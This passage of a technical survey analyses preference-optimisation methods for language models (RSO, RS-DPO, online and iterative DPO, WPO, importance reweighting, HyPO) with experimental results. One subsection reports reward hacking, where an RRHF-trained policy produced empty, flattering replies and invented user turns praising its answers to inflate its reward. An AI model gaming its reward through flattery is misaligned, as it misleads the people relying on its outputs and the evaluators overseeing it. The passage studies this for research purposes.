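The proposal also differs from the SFT model. Liu and colleagues sample at a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely tokens more likely, and allow only the 40 most probable tokens at each step. But π_sft cancels only if the proposal and the reference model are the same distribution. If the four responses were single tokens, a temperature of 0.7 would lower D's share of the proposals from 5% to 2.2%, and its share of the accepted draws at β = 1 from 29% to 17%. The algorithm doesn't correct for this, though it could by including the ratio of the two distributions in the acceptance rule.

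The largest gap is between sampling and training. RSO samples with β = 0.5, but the coefficient in its loss, which Liu and colleagues call γ, is 0.05. In DPO these are the same number. If the labels were drawn at random with the win rates that the scores imply, the logistic loss would be minimized by the target policy for β = 0.05, which in the example gives D practically always. The sampling step imitates the target policy for β = 0.5, which gives D 65% of the time. Liu and colleagues tune γ separately, which is reasonable in practice, but the pairs then don't come from the policy that the loss estimates.

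The labels are deterministic because the reward model picks the winner. *Rethinking Efficiency in Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), which applies DPO to optimisation problems, covers both noisy and deterministic labels. With noisy Bradley-Terry labels, the optimum of DPO on a finite pool is the target policy restricted to that pool. Deterministic labels keep the right order but don't single out this policy or any other finite optimum.

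Finally, rejection sampling can only choose among responses that the SFT model produces. The target policy has the same restriction, but a pool of 64 makes it much tighter. A response with an SFT probability of 0.1% appears in only 6% of pools, no matter how probable it is under the target policy.

### What it costs

Liu and colleagues count the work per prompt. With their settings, it comes to:

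| Method | Responses drawn | Reward-model comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| DPO or SLiC-HF on human pairs | 0 | 0 |
| SLiC-HF, sample-and-rank | 8 | 7 |
| Fine-tuning on the best of 64 | 64 | 63 |
| RSO | 64 | 67 |

RSO makes 67 comparisons per prompt, 63 against the baseline and four to label the pairs. For the 117,000 prompts in the Reddit TL;DR training set, this requires about 7.5 million summaries and 7.8 million comparisons.

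Liu and colleagues report that these steps took less than 10% of total training time. Sampling happens once per prompt, even if training makes several passes through the data. Sampling also runs in parallel across the whole dataset, and the reward model generates only one token per comparison. The policy was small and the summaries were short, so the share could be quite different for a large model that writes long answers.

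PPO needs four networks during training, whereas Liu and colleagues count only one for RSO. Their count assumes that the reference model's log-probabilities are computed in advance.

In exact sampling, the expected number of draws per accepted response, M, grows quickly as the target moves away from the SFT model. In the example, M is 1.2 at β = 10, 5.9 at β = 1 and 13 at β = 0.5, and it approaches 20 (1 divided by D's SFT probability) as β approaches zero.

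Approximate sampling can take fewer draws, because it can use a smaller M and ignore the few responses whose ratio exceeds it. Block and Polyanskiy show that if only the KL divergence between the target and the proposal is known, the number of draws needed grows exponentially with that divergence in the worst case, so doubling the divergence roughly squares the number. The difficulty can also vary by prompt. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) uses rejection sampling to combine several policies, and its sampler takes longer on prompts where the policies don't agree on a likely answer.

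RSO fixes the size of the pool, which stops the computation from growing but makes the sampling less accurate. A response that makes up a share q of the proposals appears 64q times on average in a pool of 64, so its average share of the eight accepted places is at most 64q/8 = 8q. No response can become more than eight times as common as it was in the proposals, so the KL divergence of the accepted responses from the proposals is at most log 8 ≈ 2.1 nats, whatever the value of β.

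Trained policies often move much further than that. In Song and colleagues' summarisation experiment, the DPO policies ended 49 to 69 nats from the reference model. Reaching 49 nats by filtering SFT samples would take at least e^49, or about 2 × 10²¹, draws for each response kept. A contrastive loss can still move the policy well beyond the accepted responses, but when the target policy is that far away, those responses come from a distribution much closer to the SFT model than the target is.

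## What the rejection-sampling experiments show

Liu and colleagues compared RSO with the same losses trained on human pairs and on unfiltered SFT samples. Rejection sampling beat unfiltered sampling in every comparison, but usually by only a few points. RSO's much larger lead over DPO on dialogue came mostly from replacing the human pairs with the SFT model's own responses, labelled by a reward model.

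### The experiment

The experiments combined three losses (DPO's logistic loss, and the hinge loss with and without a reference model) with three sources of pairs (direct, sft-sample-rank and rso-sample-rank). Sft-sample-rank and rso-sample-rank each supplied eight responses per prompt, grouped into four pairs. The policy was a T5 model with 770 million parameters, and the reward model had 11 billion. The tasks were summarizing Reddit TL;DR posts and responding to the helpfulness part of Anthropic's dialogues.

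Three automatic judges and human raters evaluated the policies. The automatic judges compared each policy's output with the human-written summary or the dataset's preferred reply. The proxy reward was the 11-billion-parameter model that had selected and labelled the training responses. It correctly predicted 73.2% of held-out human choices between summaries and 69.8% of those between replies. The gold reward came from PaLM 2-S, which was trained on the same human pairs and was slightly more accurate (76.1% and 70.2%). The third judge, AutoSxS, was PaLM 2-L prompted with a few worked examples. It gave eight verdicts per comparison, half with the two responses in reverse order.

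These are the win rates with the logistic loss:

| Task | Source of pairs | Proxy reward | Gold reward | AutoSxS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | direct (DPO) | 84.35% | 76.09% | 67.72% |
| TL;DR | sft-sample-rank | 88.63% | 78.14% | 69.02% |
| TL;DR | rso-sample-rank | 92.37% | 82.22% | 71.86% |
| Dialogue | direct (DPO) | 51.63% | 36.13% | 24.01% |
| Dialogue | sft-sample-rank | 85.09% | 58.65% | 39.56% |
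| Dialogue | rso-sample-rank | 86.94% | 59.15% | 40.98% |

The proxy reward column is the least informative, because the policy learned from the proxy reward model's labels. The gold reward model may share some of the proxy's biases, since both learned from the same human choices. AutoSxS was not trained on those choices, so it is the best of the three automatic evaluators.

On AutoSxS, rejection sampling added 2.8 points on summaries and 1.4 on dialogue. With the two hinge losses, it added between 1.9 and 2.6. These gains aren't far above the noise, since Liu and colleagues report 69.02% for sft-sample-rank in their main comparison and 68.51% in an ablation, with the same proxy score both times. But the gain has the same sign with all three losses on both tasks, so the whole pattern is unlikely to be chance.

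With a larger, 11-billion-parameter policy, the AutoSxS win rates for the three sources, in the same order, were 85.0%, 85.7% and 86.0% on summaries and 52.8%, 66.8% and 70.3% on dialogue. Rejection sampling therefore made almost no difference to the larger policy's summaries, but it helped more on dialogue than it had with the small policy.

Liu and colleagues also applied the summarisation models to CNN/DailyMail news articles, without training them on any news summaries or preferences. The win rates were 37.4%, 38.6% and 39.7%.

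Fine-tuning on only the best of the 64 samples did much worse than RSO, at 53.8% on summaries and 25.0% on dialogue. It used the same proposals and reward model, so selecting good samples doesn't fully explain RSO's results. As in the SLiC-HF experiments, the policy also benefited from training on dispreferred responses.

### What human raters preferred

Raters saw the outputs of the three policies side by side, chose the best and scored each from 1 to 5. Three people judged each item. The results for the logistic loss were:

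| Source of pairs | TL;DR, chosen as best | TL;DR, quality | Dialogue, chosen as best | Dialogue, quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| direct (DPO) | 21% | 3.84 | 15% | 3.04 |
| sft-sample-rank | 10% | 3.74 | 22% | 3.21 |
| rso-sample-rank | 48% | 4.02 | 31% | 3.37 |

Raters chose RSO's output more than twice as often as DPO's on both tasks, and the hinge loss with a reference model gave nearly the same percentages. These ratings are better evidence for rejection sampling than the AutoSxS scores because they show a much larger gap between the two sampled sources.

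On summaries, the raters also disagreed with the automatic judges by preferring the direct version to sft-sample-rank. Part of this could come from the three-way choice. The two policies trained on SFT samples probably wrote similar summaries, so raters who liked that style would usually pick the better of the two, leaving few votes for the other. But sft-sample-rank also had the lowest quality score, which raters gave to each summary separately. So the human ratings provide no evidence that replacing the human pairs with unfiltered SFT samples helped on this task. The study had 47 raters with a median of 16 tasks each, so its samples were probably small.

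### Better responses or a better labeller

On dialogue, RSO scores 17.0 points higher than DPO on AutoSxS, and 15.6 of those points come from replacing human pairs with unfiltered SFT samples. This change makes the responses more like the policy's own, but it also replaces the human labels with those of an 11-billion-parameter model and changes the number of pairs per prompt. The gain may simply come from training a small model on a larger model's labels.

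The results with the larger policy count against an explanation based on size, because the policy and the reward model both had 11 billion parameters and the same change still gained 14.0 points. A separate reward model could still be the better labeller at equal size, since this one read both responses together before choosing, whereas DPO has to express every preference through the probabilities of whole responses. As in Zhang, Zhou and Cai's experiment, better labels may account for part of the gain. Liu and colleagues didn't train on human pairs relabelled by their reward model, which would have separated the effect of better labels from the effect of different responses.

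In *RS-DPO*, Khaki, Li and colleagues (2024) made another comparison without a large teacher. Their policy, Llama 2, had 7 billion parameters, and their reward models had 6.9 billion. For each prompt, they drew 16 responses from the SFT model and trained with DPO on the best and the worst. They compared this with DPO on the same number of original pairs. GPT-4 judged each trained model's answers to 300 AlpacaEval questions against those of an older OpenAI model.

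On Anthropic's dialogues, the SFT model's own responses won 72.5% of the time and the original pairs 65.3%. This reward model was also trained on several other preference datasets, so it added new information. On WebGPT, a dataset of long answers to questions, the experiments also used a reward model trained only on WebGPT's own preferences. The advantage then fell to 69.2% against 65.6%. Each figure has a standard error of about 2.7 points, so this comparison, which best isolates the effect of the responses' source, is inconclusive.

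None of this affects the comparison between sft-sample-rank and rso-sample-rank, which used the same labeller. However, RSO used 67 reward-model comparisons per prompt instead of four, so its gains could come from using more information from the reward model, whether or not the accepted responses follow the target policy.

### Does the target distribution matter?

An ablation on Reddit summaries supports this more modest explanation. Liu and colleagues varied the number of responses and how they paired them. Random pairing uses each response once, while tournament pairing then pairs the winners with each other, as in SLiC-HF.

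| Responses | Pairing | Pairs per prompt | AutoSxS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 from the SFT model | Random | 4 | 68.51% |
| 8 from the SFT model | Tournament | 7 | 68.57% |
| 64 from the SFT model | Random | 32 | 68.84% |
| 64 from the SFT model | Tournament | 63 | 71.08% |
| 8 accepted by RSO | Random | 4 | 71.86% |
| 8 accepted by RSO | Tournament | 7 | 71.69% |

With random pairing, using 64 responses instead of eight barely helped. A tournament among all 64 came within 0.8 points of RSO, although it isn't designed to approximate the target policy. Like RSO, it favors good responses, since 31 of its 63 pairs are between responses that have already won at least once. RSO used about a sixteenth as many pairs, which is a practical advantage, but the ablation provides little evidence that its gains come from matching π* exactly.

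The results also have to fit with Tang and colleagues' finding that pairs from an already optimised policy barely improve offline training. Their policy was the same size, and their tasks included both of Liu and colleagues'. One explanation is that RSO's accepted responses are still likely under the SFT model, because they are sampled from it and the small pool limits how much selection can change their frequencies. An optimised policy has no such limit and may generate responses that the SFT model would almost never produce.

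In *West-of-N*, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) tested a stricter selection that kept only the best and worst of up to 64 samples. As the pool grew, the selected responses became less likely under the SFT model, but even at 64 samples they were orders of magnitude more likely than the responses in the human pairs.

Even when responses are likely under the SFT model, the results depend on which ones are paired. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) drew 200 responses per prompt from an SFT model, then chose pairs by how many standard deviations (σ) each reward lay from the prompt's average. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pairs of responses at +2σ and −2σ gave a length-adjusted win rate of 48.2% on AlpacaEval 2. Pairs at +2σ and +1σ, in which both responses were good, gave only 34.6%.

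RSO's β sweep fits this too. Liu and colleagues tried values of 0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5 in the acceptance rule and found that 0.5 worked best. Setting β = 0, which keeps the eight highest-scoring responses, did worse. Too much trust in the reward model can't easily explain this, because the same reward model scored the policies in this test, so a policy that had learned to exploit its errors should have scored well.

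A lack of contrast is a more plausible explanation. In the example with four responses, a typical top eight consists of three D's and five C's, so none of the pairs shows that A and B are worse. Tang and colleagues' optimised pairs probably had both problems, since the responses were far from the SFT model and uniformly good, whereas RSO at a moderate β avoids both.

The loss has its own coefficient, γ. With β fixed at 0.5, a γ of 0.05 worked better than 0.005 or 0.5.

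### Simpler ways to select pairs

Later methods have mostly kept the idea of sampling from the SFT model and selecting with a reward model, but dropped the random acceptance rule. Khaki and colleagues form every possible pair from 16 responses and keep those for which

σ((r₁ − r₂)/τ) > η

where σ is again the logistic function and τ is usually 1. A threshold η of 0.85 requires a reward gap of at least 1.73. On 10,300 dialogue prompts, this kept 32,640 of about 1.2 million possible pairs. The win rate was 74.2%, compared with 72.5% for the best and worst of 16, and it reached 79.7% when a threshold of 0.80 roughly doubled the number of pairs. On WebGPT, with the same reward model, the lower threshold reduced it from 74.9% to 67.6%. With only 300 questions, it's hard to say which threshold is better.

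Khaki and colleagues conclude that RS-DPO is robust to a weaker reward model. The threshold may contribute to this robustness, because fewer pairs pass it when a reward model gives responses similar scores. At η = 0.85, 11,458 pairs passed with the weaker WebGPT reward model and 33,755 with the stronger one. They didn't test RSO itself.

The most common recipe is even simpler: draw about five responses per prompt, take the highest-scoring one as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as dispreferred, and train with DPO. Meng and colleagues used it for some of their SimPO models. Xiao and colleagues found that increasing the number of samples from five to 200 didn't improve results on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. One model's win rate fluctuated, another's rose slightly before declining, and the other two models got worse.

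The dispreferred response seems to cause the problem. When it came from −2σ, results improved as the preferred response got better. When it was the worst of 200, the training loss was lowest but the answers weren't the best. That response may be so obviously bad that the policy learns little from avoiding it, and it may also be unlikely enough to cause the squeezing effect described earlier.

Xiao and colleagues solve this by taking the preferred response from the full pool and the dispreferred one from only five samples. Performance then rose with pool size, up to a point. If rewards follow a normal distribution, the best of 200 is on average 2.7σ above the mean and the worst of five is 1.2σ below it, so the dispreferred response is fairly ordinary. This is another departure from the maximum-likelihood argument for RSO, because the two responses in a pair come from different distributions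 and neither is π*.

Pace and colleagues instead used the best and worst of 64 samples to train a better reward model. They trained a preference model on half of the available human pairs, used it to label SFT samples, and trained a new reward model on the human and newly labeled pairs together. Accuracy on held-out human choices rose by up to 2.3 points, whereas doubling the human data typically adds about one point. When they drew only two samples per prompt, the reward model got worse, because many of the pairs were close in quality and the labels were often wrong. With larger pools, the labels agreed with GPT-4 more often.

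Discarding the selected pairs that were least likely under the SFT model further improved the reward model, mainly in its ability to pick the best of several fresh responses. This is more direct evidence that it helps to train on pairs the policy is likely to produce, although the evidence is for training reward models rather than policies.

Random acceptance hasn't disappeared. *Ada-RS* also uses it in reinforcement learning, where it filters each group of fresh responses before an otherwise unchanged update.

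### Later tests of RSO

Other groups have tested a reduced form of RSO. *LIRE* (2024), which introduced a loss for ranked lists of responses, used RSO to choose four of eight responses from Alpaca. The table compares training on the chosen responses with training on Anthropic's human preference pairs. One reward model selected the responses, and a second provided an independent check. Higher scores are better.

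| Loss | Selecting model, human pairs → RSO | Second model, human pairs → RSO |
|---|---|---|
| SLiC-HF | −1.19 → −0.88 | 0.098 → −0.013 |
| DPO | −0.92 → −0.83 | 0.023 → −0.026 |
| LIRE | −0.85 → −0.76 | 0.056 → 0.053 |

All three policies scored higher on the model used to select their training data, but none did on the other model. The number of responses per prompt also changed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rejection sampling. Still, it shows why a higher score from the selecting model is weak evidence that a policy has improved.

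*Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts* (2025) compared RSO with its own method, DoRA, which targets differences between synthetic and human-preferred responses. It again used RSO to choose four of eight responses from Alpaca, this time to train a Mistral model. With a list-wise version of DPO, RSO won 54.0% of comparisons and lost 8.5%, while DoRA won 58.5% and lost 9.5%. DoRA was also slightly ahead with LIRE's loss. RSO did better with RRHF's loss, winning 46.5% and losing 15.0%, while DoRA won 43.5% and lost 18.0%. The paper's text nevertheless describes RSO as consistently worse.

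Neither paper tested the method that Liu and colleagues proposed. Choosing four of eight samples can at most double a response's share, while choosing eight of 64 can multiply it by up to eight. In the Mistral experiment, the samples came from a different model, so the acceptance rule selected for Alpaca's target policy instead of Mistral's.

### How selection magnifies reward-model errors

RSO uses the reward model both to choose responses and to label them, so one error can distort both steps. Suppose we add a fifth response, E, to the four-response example, and E makes up 1% of SFT samples. Its true reward is 0, but the reward model mistakenly gives it 4, the highest score. Exact rejection sampling would raise E's share to 14% at β = 1 and to 49% at β = 0.5.

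RSO limits the damage by accepting eight responses from a fixed pool of 64, so E can make up at most 8% of the accepted responses. But up to 16% of the pairs could contain E, compared with 2% for unfiltered SFT samples, and the reward model would label E as preferred whenever it was paired with a different response.

Huang and colleagues give a general bound. If ε is the root-mean-square error of the reward model on SFT samples, its average error on responses from another policy π is at most about

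√C × ε, where C is the average of π(y|x)/π_sft(y|x) over responses drawn from π

In the original example, √C is 1.6 for the target policy at β = 1, 3.0 at β = 0.5, and approaches 4.5 as β goes to zero. A reward model that is accurate on ordinary samples can therefore be several times less accurate on the selected ones.

They specifically criticise the use of rejection sampling to imitate the KL-regularised target policy, as RSO does. That policy weights responses by exp(r/β), so a moderate overestimate can have an enormous effect. They prove that in some cases no choice of β gives the best achievable guarantee. Their alternative replaces the exponential with a weight that grows only linearly:

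π(y|x) = π_sft(y|x) × max(0, (r(x, y) − λ)/β)

where λ makes the probabilities sum to one. In the example with E, this gives E a share of 4% at β = 1 and 7% at β = 0.5, though β isn't on quite the same scale in the two formulas. They sample from this policy with rejection sampling too, but use it to choose final answers and not to build preference pairs.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines hacking as the point beyond which stronger selection lowers the true reward while the proxy reward keeps rising. In Liu and colleagues' main results, rejection sampling improved the scores from all four judges, so those results don't show hacking. Pace and colleagues also found no sign of it with pools of up to 64.

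The proxy win rate seems less reliable on news articles, a kind of text the reward model hadn't been trained on. With the logistic loss, rejection sampling raised the proxy win rate there by 6.7 points but the AutoSxS win rate by only 1.1, compared with 3.7 and 2.8 on Reddit summaries. Tang and colleagues saw a related problem in online training, where their proxy preference model became less accurate as the policy moved away from the responses used to train that model.

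## Drawing new samples during training, or reweighting old ones

RSO draws all its responses before training, so its pairs stay the same while the policy changes. Fresh sampling replaces the pairs during training, while reweighting keeps the old pairs but changes how much each one counts. Fresh sampling has stronger evidence behind it, but it needs a labeller that stays reliable on new kinds of responses. Reweighting needs no new labels, but its gains have been smaller and less consistent.

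### The sampling loop

Fresh sampling with DPO repeats four steps:

1. Draw two responses to each prompt in a batch from the current policy.
2. Have a reward model or an AI judge pick the better one.
3. Update the policy with the DPO loss on these pairs.
4. Return to step 1 with the updated policy.

Methods differ mainly in how much training happens in step 3. *Online DPO* draws new pairs for every update. Guo and colleagues did this in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (2024), with a language model as the judge. *Iterative DPO*, which Xu and colleagues used on SafeRLHF, works in rounds. Each round collects a large set of new pairs and then trains on all of them. This is easier to run than online DPO because generation and training are separate jobs. The pairs become off-policy during each round, but Lanchantin and colleagues' results suggest that a short delay does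 little harm.

Generating text during training is slow. An RRHF run with fresh sampling took Yuan and colleagues about 30 hours. Sampling once beforehand took 4 to 6 hours on the same kind of hardware, and training on those fixed responses took another 4 to 6.

Anyone who trains in rounds also has to decide whether to renew the reference model. Kim and colleagues argue against it. If each round solves its objective perfectly and the result becomes the next reference model, the policy after K rounds is proportional to

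π_ref(y|x) exp(K r(x, y)/β)

This is the target policy for β/K, so the KL penalty weakens with every round. In the four-response example at β = 1, D's probability is 65% after two rounds and more than 99.9% after ten. If the reference model is instead kept fixed at the original, the target is π* in every round.

### How coverage improves from round to round

Kim and colleagues' lower bound for offline learners, described earlier, comes from a base policy that rarely produces informative pairs. Their analysis of on-policy DPO shows how a policy can overcome this problem by producing informative pairs more often as it trains.

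They study policies whose log-probabilities are linear in a set of features, apart from the reference model and a normalising constant. Let r_k be a bound on the distance between the policy's parameters and those of π* after k rounds. Let C(r) be the worst coverage constant of any policy within distance r of π*. If a round uses n pairs, the next bound satisfies

r_{k+1}² = a C(r_k)/n

where a collects the number of features, β and other factors. A smaller error gives better coverage, which makes the next batch more informative and reduces the error again.

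Suppose C(r) = e^(2r), its largest possible value, and n is chosen so that √(a/n) = 0.02. Each round then turns a bound of r into 0.02e^r. Starting from 5, the bound falls to 2.97, 0.39, 0.030 and 0.021 before levelling off. Drawing all four batches from the starting policy would only lower it to 1.48. But if each batch were a quarter as large, the first round would raise the bound to 5.9, and further rounds would never bring it below its starting value.

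This is the reason for the batch-size condition in their theorem. Each batch must be at least of order C(R), where R limits how far π* can be from the base policy. Above that size, the error shrinks by a constant factor per round until it reaches a floor set by the batch size. To reach an error of ε, on-policy DPO needs a total of about

max(R²/ε², C(R) log(R/ε))

pairs, while an offline learner needs about C(R)/ε² in the worst case. With R = 5, C(R) = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, that is roughly 39,000 pairs against a million, ignoring constants.

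On-policy DPO still suffers from poor coverage in the first batch, because it has to sample that batch from the base policy. Kim and colleagues suggest using more samples early, when coverage is worst, and again at the end, when precision matters most. The theorem also assumes that the policy can represent π* and that labels reflect people's true preferences according to the Bradley-Terry model. With a learned labeller, the policy converges to the labeller's preferences instead.

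Their experiments agree with the theory in direction. On Reddit summaries, offline DPO made five passes over the pairs from the first on-policy round. It levelled off early and then got worse, while on-policy DPO kept improving over five rounds. They also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts, with a reward model as the labeller:

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted |
|---|---|
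| Starting model | 32.0% |
| Offline DPO, three passes | 41.3% |
| On-policy DPO, round 1 | 39.8% |
| On-policy DPO, round 2 | 43.2% |
| On-policy DPO, round 3 | 45.4% |

The lead over offline DPO is about four points. Lanchantin and colleagues found a lead of about 30 points on the same benchmark when they updated the generator at every step. Their labeller and training settings differed, so sampling frequency may explain only part of the difference between the two leads.

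Kim and colleagues also tested their warning about renewing the reference model. REBEL, a method that fits differences in reward and uses the previous policy as its reference, peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. A version that corrects for the accumulated reward kept improving and reached 44.1%. The differences match the prediction but are small.

### When the policy learns to please the labeller

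The more a policy can explore, the more chances it has to find responses the reward model scores too highly. Yuan and colleagues saw this when they tried RRHF with fresh samples, starting from Alpaca and renewing the sampling policy every 32 updates. They measured *perplexity* with GPT-2, an older language model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a high value means GPT-2 assigns the text's tokens low probability on average.

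| Source of the model's own samples | Reward | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None (Alpaca before RRHF) | −1.18 | 14.3 |
| Starting model | −1.02 | 14.8 |
| Policy from the previous round, third round | −0.94 | 14.5 |
| Current policy | 0.34 | 63.78 |
| Current policy, with a KL penalty | −0.86 | 19.76 |

A reward of 0.34 is far above the −1.24 average for the human-preferred replies in the dataset, but it does not reflect better quality. Yuan and colleagues read the outputs and found friendly replies with no content, which thanked the user, said that everything sounded great and offered more help. Some models also generated extra turns in which the assistant asked whether its answer had helped and the user enthusiastically said yes. The team cut off these invented turns before scoring.

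The jump in reward and the empty replies are better evidence that something was wrong than perplexity, which wouldn't have proved it alone. A LLaMA model trained with RRHF on fixed samples had a perplexity of 67 but an unremarkable reward of −1.34.

Subtracting a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 from the reward lowered the reward to −0.86 and the perplexity to 19.76. That reward is still the best among the runs that seem sound. But the penalty requires a reference model and another coefficient to tune, and RRHF's simplicity came from avoiding both.

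Sampling in rounds was safer here, perhaps because the policy had fewer chances to adapt to the reward model's flaws. Human raters compared answers from the first and second rounds on 100 prompts. They preferred the second round's answer in 10 cases and called the other 90 ties.

A fixed reward model becomes less reliable as the policy changes because it was trained to be accurate only on the responses it saw. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) treats this as covariate shift. If the reward model can't represent human preferences exactly, then with unlimited pairs from the SFT model it learns the best approximation for SFT responses. The best approximation for the current policy's responses generally has different parameters, so more pairs from the SFT model won't correct the error.

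New human labels on the policy's latest responses would fix the mismatch, but collecting them is slow and expensive. Ackermann and colleagues instead retrain the reward model on the old pairs, giving more weight to those that resemble the current policy's responses.

### The weight of a pair

Suppose the pairs came from μ, but we want the average loss on pairs from another policy π. If two responses are independent samples from μ, the probability of a labelled pair is

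μ(y_w|x) × μ(y_l|x) × P(y_w preferred to y_l | x)

For pairs from π, the first two factors change but the last doesn't, because people's preferences between two texts don't depend on who wrote them. Dividing the second probability by the first gives the *importance weight*:

w = [π(y_w|x)/μ(y_w|x)] × [π(y_l|x)/μ(y_l|x)]

Multiplying each pair's loss by w makes the average loss over pairs sampled from μ equal, in expectation, to the average unweighted loss over pairs sampled from π. This works for both the reward-model loss and the DPO loss, provided μ gives nonzero probability to every response π can produce.

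In the four-response example, let μ be the SFT model and π the target policy π*. A pair of C and D gets a weight of (0.323/0.15) × (0.293/0.05) ≈ 12.6, and a pair of A and B gets 0.23. Comparisons of C with D make up 1.5% of the data, and the weight raises their influence to 18.9%, their share under π*.

Reweighting adds noise. A common rule of thumb estimates the effective sample size as the number of pairs divided by the average squared weight. That average is about 7 here, so 1,000 weighted pairs give an estimate about as noisy as one from 143 pairs drawn from π*.

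With real responses, the weights become far more extreme because each ratio is a product over tokens. For a pair of 100-token responses, the weight is 1.05²⁰⁰ ≈ 17,000 if π gives every token 5% more probability than μ does, and 0.95²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000035 if π gives every token 5% less. The first pair counts about 500 million times as much as the second, so a few pairs with large weights would determine the gradient.

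Several methods reduce the variance of the weights but introduce some bias. Clipping replaces any weight above a limit with the limit. Flattening raises each weight to a power η between 0 and 1. Length normalisation replaces the product of token ratios with their geometric mean. For the two pairs above, normalising each response separately gives weights of 1.05² ≈ 1.10 and 0.95² ≈ 0.90. These weights are easy to train with, but the weighted data no longer match the distribution of π.

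### A reweighted reward model

Ackermann and colleagues weighted the reward model's loss and trained the policy with PPO. After every 100,000 training samples, they retrained the reward model on the original pairs, weighted towards the current policy, and made that policy the new reference model. A larger reward model supplied the preferences and judged the results. With a 1-billion-parameter model on Reddit summaries, the win rate against reference summaries rose from 62.9% for ordinary PPO to 73.6% with two retrainings. The method also beat PPO in four other combinations of model and dataset. For a 6.9-billion-parameter model, the team used GRPO instead of PPO, and the version with reweighting again did better (79.8% against 64.9%).

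It is less clear that the weights caused the improvement. The team used η = 0.001, which turns the weights of 17,000 and 0.000035 above into about 1.01 and 0.99. In a separate comparison with one run per method, PPO reached 59.6%. Renewing the reference model, which weakens the KL constraint, but keeping the original reward model gave 67.5%. Adding one reweighted reward model gave 68.6%, and adding two gave 71.7%. Most of the gain therefore came from the weaker KL constraint. A retrained reward model may also help just because its flaws differ from those the policy has learned to exploit.

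The success of the renewed reference model is consistent with Kim and colleagues' warning because the papers measure different things. A policy can win more comparisons while moving away from the π* defined by the original reference model.

### WPO: weighting by the current policy

Importance weights require the probability of each response under μ, which nobody can compute for a public dataset from unknown or proprietary models. Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) avoid this in *WPO* by using only the current policy's probabilities. They imagine drawing endless pairs from the current policy and keeping only those that already have a label in the dataset. Each pair would then appear in proportion to π(y_w|x)π(y_l|x), so Weighted Preference Optimization (WPO) multiplies each pair's DPO loss by that product. No gradient flows through the weight, so training can't lower the loss by making difficult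 pairs less probable.

Ackermann and colleagues point out that this is a true off-policy correction only if μ is uniform. For example, when training starts on the SFT model's own samples, the pairs are already on-policy, so every importance weight is 1. But in the four-response example, WPO's product is 0.15 for A and B and 0.0075 for C and D. WPO would therefore weight the common comparison 20 times as heavily as the rare one, although the common one already appears 20 times as often.

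Zhou and colleagues reduce this distortion in their practical version. First, they replace each response's probability with the geometric mean of its token probabilities. For the pair with average log-probabilities of −1.4 and −2.0 per token, the weight becomes e^(−3.4) ≈ 0.033 instead of e^(−82). Then they divide each token's probability by the average probability of a token sampled from the policy, which is the sum of the squared probabilities of all tokens. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, this sum is 0.54, and the tokens' factors are 1.30, 0.37, 0.17 and 0.02. The division gives the policy's own samples similar weights even on prompts where the policy is uncertain, which is part of what dividing by μ does in a proper importance weight.

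WPO raised DPO's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 20.6% to 24.4% with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and from 28.2% to 33.8% with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. These results are averages over five runs, using UltraFeedback pairs from other models. Without the division, WPO scored 22.0% with the Mistral model, so the division accounts for more than half of that model's gain. The same weights raised IPO's score from 25.0% to 29.4% but barely changed SimPO's.

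Weighting pairs only by the dispreferred response's probability worked about as well as full WPO, while weighting only by the preferred response's probability did worse than plain DPO in most settings. This fits the squeezing effect, since WPO gives less weight to pairs whose dispreferred response is already unlikely. WPO may therefore help by preventing harmful updates, whether or not it simulates on-policy training.

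Ackermann and colleagues' tests support a cautious view of WPO. They used pairs generated by the SFT model, so the initial mismatch was small. WPO beat DPO by 3.3 points with one summarisation model, scored within about a point of it with three others, and trailed it by 1.5 and 3.1 points on chat prompts. Zhou and colleagues also accept that WPO doesn't fully close the gap to training on fresh samples.

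### What weights cannot supply

Reweighting only scales the losses of pairs already in the dataset, so if the dataset contains no sample of D, no choice of weights will reveal that D is the best response. The formula is right on average over many datasets, because the few that contain a very rare response would give it an enormous weight. But training uses a single dataset, which will almost certainly be missing a response with a log-probability of −40 under μ.

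Ackermann and colleagues note that language models satisfy the formal condition because a softmax gives every response some probability, but this gives little protection in practice. Clipping and flattening make training more stable, but they can't restore the missing comparisons either. The policy's behaviour on responses missing from the data still depends on how it generalises from those in the data.

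### Fresh samples without fresh labels

Song and colleagues address responses missing from the fixed training pairs with less work than labelling them would take. They train on the fixed pairs with the DPO loss and add a KL penalty measured on fresh samples. Their method, Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), is unrelated to the HyPO that modifies the reference margin.

Each update draws a batch of labelled pairs and a batch of prompts. The policy writes a response to each prompt, and nobody judges it. The method minimises

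L_DPO + λ KL(π ‖ π_ref)

and estimates the gradient of the KL term by averaging, over the fresh responses,

log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) × ∇log π(y|x)

If DPO has accidentally made some absent response much more likely than it was under the reference model, that response will start to appear among the samples. Its log ratio is large and positive, so the penalty pushes its probability back down.

On Reddit summaries, the gains were similar at both model sizes. For the model with 1.4 billion parameters, the win rate rose from 42.2% to 46.4% and the KL divergence fell from 44.9 to 27.1. For general chat, Song and colleagues trained only the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 26.0% before training, 28.4% with DPO and 30.7% with the hybrid method. DPO lowered the model's MT-Bench score from 8.10 to 7.75, while the hybrid method left it almost unchanged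 at 8.09.

The method needs no reward model or critic, but it must generate text during training. Its training signal can indicate that an unfamiliar response has become too common, but not whether that response is good. A PPO model from earlier work with a similar setup still had a higher win rate on summaries.

### Training for the worst case

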